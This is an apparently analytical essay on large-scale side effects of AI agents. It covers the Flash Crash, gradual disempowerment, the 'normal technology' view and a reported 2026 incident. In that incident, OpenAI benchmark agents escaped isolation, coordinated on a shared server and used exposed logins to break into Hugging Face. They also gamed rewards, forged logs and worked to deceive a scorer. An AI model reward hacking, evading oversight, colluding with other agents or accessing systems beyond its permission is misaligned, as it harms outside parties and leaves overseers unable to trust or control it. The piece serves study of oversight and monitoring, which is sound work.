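The investor left the selling to a program set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. On 6 May it sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, although the rule sounds careful because someone who makes only a small share of the trades shouldn't swamp a market. On an earlier occasion, the same investor had combined manual trading with programs that did take account of price and time, and had needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

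High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. After several minutes they began to sell, often to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though there were hardly any new buyers. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the market, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

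At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. By then the fall had spread to the stock market through traders who profit from price differences between markets. The Dow Jones index lost more than 600 points within 15 minutes, though it closed only 347 down. Many firms' programs had stopped trading, and with so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The selling program kept running until about 2:51 and sold all 75,000 contracts, as instructed.

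Observers disagreed about the cause. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Daly, in the trade press column *The Telltale Trade*, denied that the problem was systemic and blamed one ill-timed trade, which "could have happened to anyone". In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, partly over thousands of E-mini orders he had placed just before the crash, so misuse may have contributed. But one large sale doesn't explain why the price collapsed within minutes, because the same investor had sold as much before without such a collapse. The explanation must also include the other traders' programs and the selling program's response to the volume they created.

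Regulators responded with two main remedies. Under a pilot scheme, exchanges paused trading in a share whose price moved too far too fast. The SEC also proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all American exchanges, so that its staff could reconstruct what had happened. The audit trail is close to cross-developer monitoring, but it was slow to build, and brokers began sending it their orders only in 2020. The pauses didn't fully solve the problem. On 24 August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the shares they held, and Encyclopedia.pub says the new rules proved inadequate.

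The damage in 2010 was repairable for three reasons. Every E-mini order passed through one exchange, which could stop them all at once. Traders knew roughly what the shares were worth, so they could recognise an absurd price. The exchanges could also cancel completed trades. If thousands of agents emptied a fishery or ran down a country's stock of medicines, cancelling the transactions would not restore the fish or the medicines.

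### From a systemic effect to a permanent one

Critch and Russell treat the Flash Crash as an instance of a more general danger. They sort large-scale harms from AI into six types, according to whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. In five types, an identifiable creator underestimated the technology's effects, was indifferent to them, or built something that criminals or states use as a weapon. In the remaining type, which they call diffusion of responsibility, no single institution is primarily responsible for creating or deploying the processes that do the harm.

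Their story of how this could threaten everybody begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that companies automate their management, and then almost everything else, because firms that insist on human workers can't match the others' prices. Living standards rise in most countries. Automated companies in construction, utilities, freight, materials and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their goals are a blend of profit, size and market share that the software learned by imitating business leaders. By the time people are sure that these goals are harming them, they depend on the companies for basic necessities and can't agree on how to shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

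Critch and Russell argue for the competitive pressure in this story, and it is plausible. They also cite oil and tobacco as precedents for how hard it is to restrain an industry that people built themselves. But they assume without argument that machines could run a complete loop of production without people, including the mines and the repairs, and that governments would fail to agree on a shutdown while one would still cause little disruption. The oil and tobacco companies never escaped regulation for good, so the precedents are better evidence for a long delay in regulation than for a permanent loss of control.

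Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a fuller argument for permanence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Voting, strikes and consumer choice are part of the reason. A less visible reason is that these institutions can't function without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national income has gone to labour, so companies have to produce what people want and pay them for their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and those police have families in the population. A culture needs people to pass it on, and an ideology that ruins its own communities tends to disappear with them.

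If AI did nearly all of this work more cheaply, institutions would no longer have a practical need to keep people healthy, educated and content. This could happen without any agent disobeying anyone. A company or ministry that replaced its staff with agents would be acting reasonably, and one that refused would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, both of which they count as enormous losses. In the milder one, people live comfortably but no longer control anything. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because automated industries outbid them.

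Some evidence suggests that governments are more responsive to citizens they depend on. Rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or similar sources, don't need to tax their citizens much and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception. It has large oil revenues but remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil. Every oil state also still needs human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what a government would do if it needed nobody.

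Kulveit and colleagues mostly assume that AI will come to outperform people in almost every role, including supervising AI. They give reasons to expect strong pressure in that direction, such as the ease of copying AI labour and the lighter regulation it faces. If people kept an advantage in even a modest share of essential work, they would also keep some bargaining power, and the argument would be much weaker. The claim that the loss would be permanent also depends on this assumption.

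In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe. Many smaller disruptions from AI interact and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" picture, in which the catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

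Her illustration is set in 2040, when forged images and targeted propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices give attackers a way into essential services. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, nobody trusts official information enough to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

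Kasirzadeh argues carefully that failures can spread and amplify each other in connected systems, and studies of power grids and financial markets support this. She gives much less argument for the collapse being irreversible. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation. Her example is COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a disruption can spread, but most economies recovered from it. Moreover, the trigger in her scenario is a deliberate attack, which is misuse. Ordinary agents' side effects might have made the world more fragile beforehand, but they don't cause the collapse.

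The collapse Kasirzadeh describes is also hard to combine with gradual disempowerment, although people who worry about one often worry about the other. Disempowerment requires automated institutions to keep working well enough to do without people. A blackout across three continents would switch off many agents, and those still running would suddenly need human labour again. An estimate of the combined risk should therefore treat the two largely as alternatives.

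Hammond and colleagues don't attempt the step to existential scale. They mention earlier work on catastrophes, including Critch and Russell's stories, and explain that they want more concrete examples "at a more modest scale". What they argue for is the claim that groups of agents can fail in ways that tests of single agents don't reveal. They expect agents to spread into energy, transport and other critical infrastructure, but when they wrote, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare. (Kulveit and Kasirzadeh are both among the report's contributors, so the agreement between these works isn't entirely independent.)

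Simulations could help test the larger claims. Hammond and colleagues call for open-ended simulations and studies of how well the results match real deployments, while Kasirzadeh wants models that could identify early warning signs of a collapse. For now, the argument that the harm could reach existential scale consists largely of scenarios, historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives. We can use these to show that a permanent loss is conceivable, but not to estimate how likely it is.

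### Whether markets, courts and voters would correct the drift

One objection is that societies respond when things get worse. In the parts example, suppliers would soon raise their prices, so spare parts would no longer be a cheap precaution. People who suffered losses could sue. If agents put millions out of work, the unemployed could vote for parties that promised to tax the automated companies and share out the money. Trading halts became more common after the Flash Crash because it frightened people who had the power to change the rules.

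Kulveit and colleagues give three replies to this objection. One is that institutions' influence on each other has no built-in tendency to help people. States regulate companies, but companies also lobby states, and the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. An economy that no longer needed people would have even more money to spend on such influence.

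Another reply is that a correction can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes the automated companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on the government's payments while it no longer depends on their taxes, so they have less to bargain with if it stops listening to them. Everything now depends on the state, which is also replacing its officials and police with AI.

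They also argue that companies, ministries, armies and media organisations would all have similar reasons to replace people at the same time. Checks and balances work when a healthy institution restrains a failing one, but here none of these institutions would be in a good position to stop the others.

Kasirzadeh faces a related objection, that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict how they will combine. She answers that the complexity is real, however inconvenient, and that it calls for better monitoring of warning signs and thresholds. This defence is fair, but she concedes that such monitoring still needs significant development.

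The replies from Kulveit and colleagues show how correction could fail, but they are most convincing about a late stage, when people have already lost most of their economic power. They are weaker about the years before that, when workers can still strike and the government still needs taxpayers. Both groups could then demand limits, and the payments to citizens could come with legal protections that are hard to repeal. Whether people would act in time depends partly on how early the trouble becomes visible. Kulveit and colleagues give a discouraging example, a simplified model in which AI takes over every task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. The model doesn't establish that real wages would behave this way, but if they did, workers would be getting raises during the years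 when it was easiest to change course.

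## The view that the effects will stay limited and correctable

Some researchers accept that AI agents will have harmful side effects, some of them serious, but doubt that any will reach existential scale. They expect people to keep deciding how much agents may do, and to repair the damage much as they did with earlier technologies. The main text is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously but over decades. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry, though he sees many bottlenecks between a more capable model and any such effect.

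Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and don't assign probabilities to it. They leave out military AI, which they think needs a separate analysis.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge allow them to alter the planet's climate. By this definition, a system can be very capable and have almost no power, like a chess program that beats every human player but can only choose chess moves.

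Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared route to catastrophe into two steps: AI systems turn capability into power, and then people lose control of the powerful systems. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step by limiting what capable systems can reach.

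They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. (Persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity doesn't count, since people do that anyway.) If they are wrong about persuasion, the argument is much weaker, because an agent that could persuade people to act against their own interests could probably also get them to reveal a password.

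An obvious objection is that an agent can take power that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026) that agents can carry out cyberattacks on their own. They attribute this to unique properties of cyberattacks and deny that rogue agents pose an endless list of other dangers. Their view would be wrong if agents started to acquire money, laboratory access or human helpers without permission, as agents have already done with access to computers.

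People may also choose to give the power to AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself foresees that chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI.

### Slow adoption and access in stages

A new method has to become a product, and then people have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar delay with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

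Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find that AI is adopted most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic shows why institutions are right to be slow. It did well in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases.

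This suggests that planning agents will get access in stages. A company might let an agent book meetings, then make small purchases, and run the payroll only after a long record of good work. The agent's side effects would then show up while they were still small.

The economic part of this argument has held up fairly well. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted it in May 2026, when American growth was about average and unemployment was below 5%. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he didn't accept the part about risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that AI will diffuse slowly altogether.

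Competition is the main reason to doubt that companies will be patient. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person must approve everything an AI system does, usually either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe product wins the market. They answer that steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies also competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. However, that regulation came only after many accidents, and nobody can learn this way from a harm that happens only once.

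Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race between countries, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model that makes this look optimistic. In the model, two rivals choose whether to race or pause, and a large advantage for the winner reduces the scope for a rational agreement more than any other factor. The article quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this is a race to develop models, which needn't lead anybody to deploy them carelessly. They suggest watching how fast organisations adopt AI for consequential tasks. Their argument would be weaker if banks and grid operators let agents act unsupervised within a year or two of a product's release.

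Slow adoption doesn't help if an agent causes harm before anyone adopts it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, so people needn't worry as much about the speed of development. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated. In their September 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they paid too little attention to development and evaluation. This concession weakens their case for worrying less about speed.

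### Why a reckless planner should fail commercially

A well-known thought experiment imagines an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips and which takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In response, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to get paperclips from a shop "as quickly as possible". They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would switch it off and redesign it, so it would never be in a position to take over the world's resources. They also think that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period will do badly in open-ended work, which would make them more useless than dangerous.

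Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious, had the best safety record, and now leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence, and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that Waymo's safety helped it succeed commercially.

Market pressure works for cars because crashes are visible and people know whose car was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it hasn't worked for social media, where researchers still can't agree on which harms the recommendation algorithms caused. Many side effects of planning agents seem closer to those of social media, because they fall on people other than the customer. The market is therefore much more reliable at removing agents that make errors than agents that have side effects. Even visible bad behaviour doesn't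 always disqualify a model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship model when METR reported its attempts to cheat.

A planner might also behave well only until it had enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem on which developers have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internals. Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors think tests will fail on the most capable planners. One could find out how well the commercial filter works by looking at why companies withdraw agents. If they rarely do so over harm to people who aren't their customers, the filter offers those people little protection.

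### Whether language models already know what people mean

Another version of the argument relies on training data instead of the market. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a model told to do something "as quickly as possible" should interpret that as excluding theft. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o supports this version.

Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* makes the same point as Yudkowsky's outcome pump, with King Midas as the example. This alone doesn't answer the argument, because people use a language model so that they don't have to list every condition. But the model may lack facts. Even a perfectly considerate agent would cancel the contract that a father's emergency alarm depends on if it didn't know about the alarm.

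Giving the agent access to the user's emails and medical records might solve that problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor object to such broad access because it creates new security risks. They want agents to have access only to what a task requires. This restriction is ordinary security practice, but it also withholds information about the user's life that would help an agent interpret a goal sensibly. Advocates of the limited-effects view therefore can't get the full benefit of both restricted access and sensible interpretation.

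Yudkowsky raised a more serious difficulty, that a model can know a norm without following it. Researchers could measure this gap by asking a model whether an action is acceptable, then giving it a long task in which that action is the easiest way to succeed. The common-sense argument gets stronger if better models more often do what they say they should, especially in real use, where they have less reason to suspect a test.

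### Permissions, audits and redundancy

Narayanan and Kapoor want most protection to come from outside the model. Under the principle of *least privilege*, an agent gets only the access it needs, so an agent arranging a phone contract might have a payment card with a £50 limit and no way to open other accounts. Auditors periodically check its record, and monitoring software alerts a person when its behaviour looks unusual. Designers can make actions reversible, add a circuit breaker that halts the system when a set threshold is crossed, and duplicate critical components so one failure doesn't stop the whole system.

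The benefit of layering controls depends on whether they fail independently. As an invented example, suppose agents attempt a million harmful actions and each of three controls misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, 1,000 actions get through. If all three controls run on the same model and miss the same actions, 100,000 get through. Controls on single agents also do little about systemic effects. In the parts shortage, every order could have been within its agent's spending limit.

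Evidence from the summer of 2026 is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor say that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but that OpenAI hadn't used them. This suggests the controls work, but it weakens a theory that relies on companies using them, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit they had been too confident that companies would. They now describe AI control as an unsolved problem that needs much more investment to keep pace with the agents. The AI Futures Project says control cannot be enough unless the systems also have acceptable aims.

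Two things would help settle this: whether AI companies adopt the known controls now that they have had a public scare, and whether agents get past controls that a company has applied properly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the first a test of their framework. They would find the second much harder to explain than a break-in that followed from negligence.

### Resilience instead of prevention

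Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They contrast it with *nonproliferation*, restricting who can obtain powerful AI. They think nonproliferation would fail because the techniques are widely known. It would also leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

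The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that restricting AI models can gain at most a few months, because freely available models are only that far behind the best ones. It argues that the effort would be better directed at defending hospitals, schools and power grids. Its precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but defenders used them too and became better protected.

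Hugging Face's response to the July attack gives this view some support. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), AI helped the company detect and reconstruct the intrusion. The leading models' safety rules blocked some of the analysis, so the company turned to GLM, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then replaced the stolen credentials and tightened its access controls.

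Narayanan and Kapoor also object to making policy from estimates like Carlsmith's, because there are no past cases or precise models to base the numbers on. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. The comparison is comforting because astronomers had seven years before the possible impact to make those measurements. With a very capable planner, people might learn that the risk was real only when the catastrophe happened.

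Resilience helps least against existential harm, which by definition leaves nothing to recover. The New Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a somewhat more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If such an attack disabled the tools people needed to fight it, being able to repair ordinary damage wouldn't help much.

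Narayanan and Kapoor answer with what they call the continuity hypothesis. They point out that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. This is evidence of a warning period, but the sample is biased because investigators hear mainly about the agents that hide badly. Tracking how long misbehaviour goes unnoticed would be more informative. If old and well-hidden cases start to turn up in the logs, the warning period is probably shorter than it looks.

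### The argument that existential worries divert effort

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says that talk of "rogue" agents makes good headlines but obscures many important issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the word but insists that the systems still pose risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor take this argument further. They write that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, discrimination, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than the catastrophic risks. They regard these harms as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They also think some protections against a superintelligence would make these harms worse. Putting a few companies or one government in charge of powerful AI might help contain a rogue system, but it would also concentrate power, which is one of the harms they fear most.

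The conflict is real for measures that concentrate power but much weaker for others. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research on AI control help with both kinds of harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor support all of them. Attention also doesn't seem to be strictly limited. American state legislatures considered 700 AI bills in 2024, the same year as a fierce dispute over California's bill on catastrophic risks, though they might have considered more without the dispute. A better test would be whether legislatures and research funders cut their work on present harms when existential risk gets more attention. If both kinds of work grow together, the diversion argument applies mainly to measures that concentrate power.

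### Existing duties and sector regulators

On this view, existential side effects don't require a special overseer. Narayanan and Kapoor give deployers and developers the primary responsibility for preventing accidents, and want safety regulation to fill the gaps that market incentives leave. Most high-risk sectors already have rules that apply with or without AI. A hospital that used an agent to order medicines would still have its ordinary duties to patients, and health regulators would still supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to focus on how organisations use AI, since a developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. They also prefer several regulators to one, and want control to be as close to the user as possible.

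Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose all regulation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't apply to laws against the harms of present AI, such as deepfakes. In September 2026 they went further and said that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI developed, deployed and used the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

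David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation, was sceptical about catastrophe when he joined the company in 2023. He has since resigned, and according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* he wants governments to regulate advanced models much as they regulate nuclear power or aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor also admire aviation safety, but they admire the regulator for holding AI in aircraft to the same standards as everything else in aircraft, while Robinson wants that kind of oversight for the models themselves.

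Sector regulators are poorly placed to see an effect that builds up across several industries. A shortage that began with purchasing agents in manufacturing might reach hospitals before any regulator saw its full extent. Narayanan and Kapoor propose early-warning systems and cooperation between agencies, though they concede that the American federal government isn't known for being good at this.

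## What planning agents did in 2025 and 2026, and who noticed

The dispute over how bad side effects could get is partly about the future, but both sides can examine what agents have already done. The evidence consists of one large incident that several organisations investigated, some smaller incidents, and some experiments. Agents have harmed outsiders without anyone asking them to, and in the largest case the victim noticed before the developer did.

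### A hacking test that reached a real company

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and gave some agents enough budget to run for days.

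*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, where they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, partly with software.

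Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw the agent had to use didn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents and had meant to isolate them from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal server, and some noticed traces of the others there. On the night of 8 July, one agent used the server to leave a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

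They soon found a way to calculate the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating, so they spent days on large joint projects to deceive it. OpenAI hadn't built such a check, and the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received full marks.

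One agent acted as an organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the results. "Recruiters" pressured agents with little budget left to volunteer for these experiments.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. On 10 July an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and shared them. Early the next morning the same agent made Hugging Face's servers return private files, and that afternoon another agent began running its own commands on the servers. Over 90% of the agents then active on the message board joined in, and about 700 took part in all. Roughly 95% of those ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and had never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6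 Sol, which customers were already using with more safeguards.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The reconstruction showed that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity benchmarks. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets it hosts. One agent proposed a change to the company's private code, but it never took effect.

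The damage was therefore limited, though little of this was due to OpenAI's oversight. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of them mistook the lockout for a technical fault and waited for the service to come back.

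### What the agents were after

The published accounts disagree about the motive. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and Hugging Face drew the same conclusion from its own logs. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the attackers were trying to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

Their explanation fits the order of events better, since agents that can already calculate every answer have little reason to steal an answer key. The two accounts could both be partly right. The first search for Hugging Face logins began when an agent was trying to open a restricted set of records showing how another model had handled similar tasks, which could help with either aim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the attack an elaborate cover-up. That is fair if it means the agents were hiding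 their cheating from grading software. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent's written reasoning about altering its records was aimed at deceiving people.

Wijk and colleagues read transcripts in which agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined it anyway because it would help the group's research. This mostly settles another disagreement, over whether the models regarded their work as cheating. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that they might not have. Hundreds of agents at once showed the gap Yudkowsky described between knowing a norm and following it, though they were under heavy pressure to pass a test.

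The break-in was a side effect in the sense used earlier. OpenAI had set a goal inside a sealed test, and that goal did not require any contact with Hugging Face. The agents also treated computing power, logins and control of servers as useful for the task, much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But they sought these things for a test score, and Wijk and colleagues report that the organising agent seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it found no link to the programs it had to attack.

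### Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The table combines its own report with Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training left notes for each other on the internal server | Nothing that OpenAI's report records |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server | An OpenAI team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access |
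| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights on the server | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agent traffic brought the server down | OpenAI found the intrusion and closed the gap |
| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder and locked it out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
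| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security tool raised an alert |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers |
| 21 July | | OpenAI made this public |

Hugging Face locked the agents out about two and a half days after they had taken the first private files. OpenAI needed nine days from the same point to find out what they had done. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how it found out, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because somebody had used them in the attack.

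The 19 July alert was about the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's report, these actions were not part of the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. It is unclear when OpenAI would have found out on its own if the agents had harmed only outsiders.

OpenAI had the data. The messages were on a server it ran, and after the incident it searched millions of old runs for similar behaviour. A single agent's log might show only an odd file or a request for help, but anyone who looked across all the agents would have seen hundreds of them discussing the same attack. Only OpenAI was in a position to do this kind of checking, which is called fleet monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have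 led to an earlier response. It also says that the people who led its incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages when the company repaired the server in early July, although another team had seen such messages in May.

Between 16 and 20 July, nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. A side effect can do further harm if the victim takes it for a deliberate attack and blames the wrong party, and this risk grows each day the developer doesn't recognise the agents as its own.

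### How far the investigation can be trusted

OpenAI provided all the data for the METR and Redwood investigation, set the period it covered and could remove confidential details. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues admit that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their claims.

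They had to leave most of the reading to AI, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They also couldn't run the research model that had done most of the hacking.

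The transcripts aren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, but a well-made forgery would be harder to find.

These problems affect the message count less than the findings about what the agents wanted. The count comes from a copy of the server's contents, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting a message. The agents' motives are harder to establish because they have to be interpreted from the agents' reasoning, often through another model's summary. The investigators did not set out to determine how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse if doing so had helped them.

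### Ordinary tasks with a missing piece

Because the agents in this incident were built and instructed to hack, a critic could argue that it reveals little about agents that do office work. The events of May are more relevant to those agents because they began with dull tasks.

On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because OpenAI had cut off the agent's internet access. It tried to get online through an internal server and failed. A few days later another agent, which needed a missing file from a protein database, left a note on that server asking whether anyone had it. A third, looking for the same file, tried a login that a Hugging Face user had exposed. By the end of the month agents had used several such logins to create a repository on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to use other people's accounts,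 and the account holders had no way of knowing that the activity came from a training exercise.

OpenAI found a similar case in which an agent had to publish a post on a practice website and make it show a particular time. The website offered no way to set the time, but the agent discovered that it had more control over the computer than it should have had, and changed the time directly. It received a positive reward, which makes such behaviour more likely in future, and OpenAI did not realise that it was rewarding its agents for such workarounds. According to OpenAI's review, this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

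In all these cases the agent lacked something it needed and kept trying. The pattern is even clearer in ExploitGym, where the 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason also joined more often.

OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. None of the three is rare by itself, though the combination may be. In its report, OpenAI admits that it is difficult to ensure every training task can be solved as intended. It also calls persistence crucial for complex work and says it trains its leading models to communicate with one another. Users will certainly give agents impossible tasks too,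 usually without knowing it.

### Three companies that Anthropic's models entered

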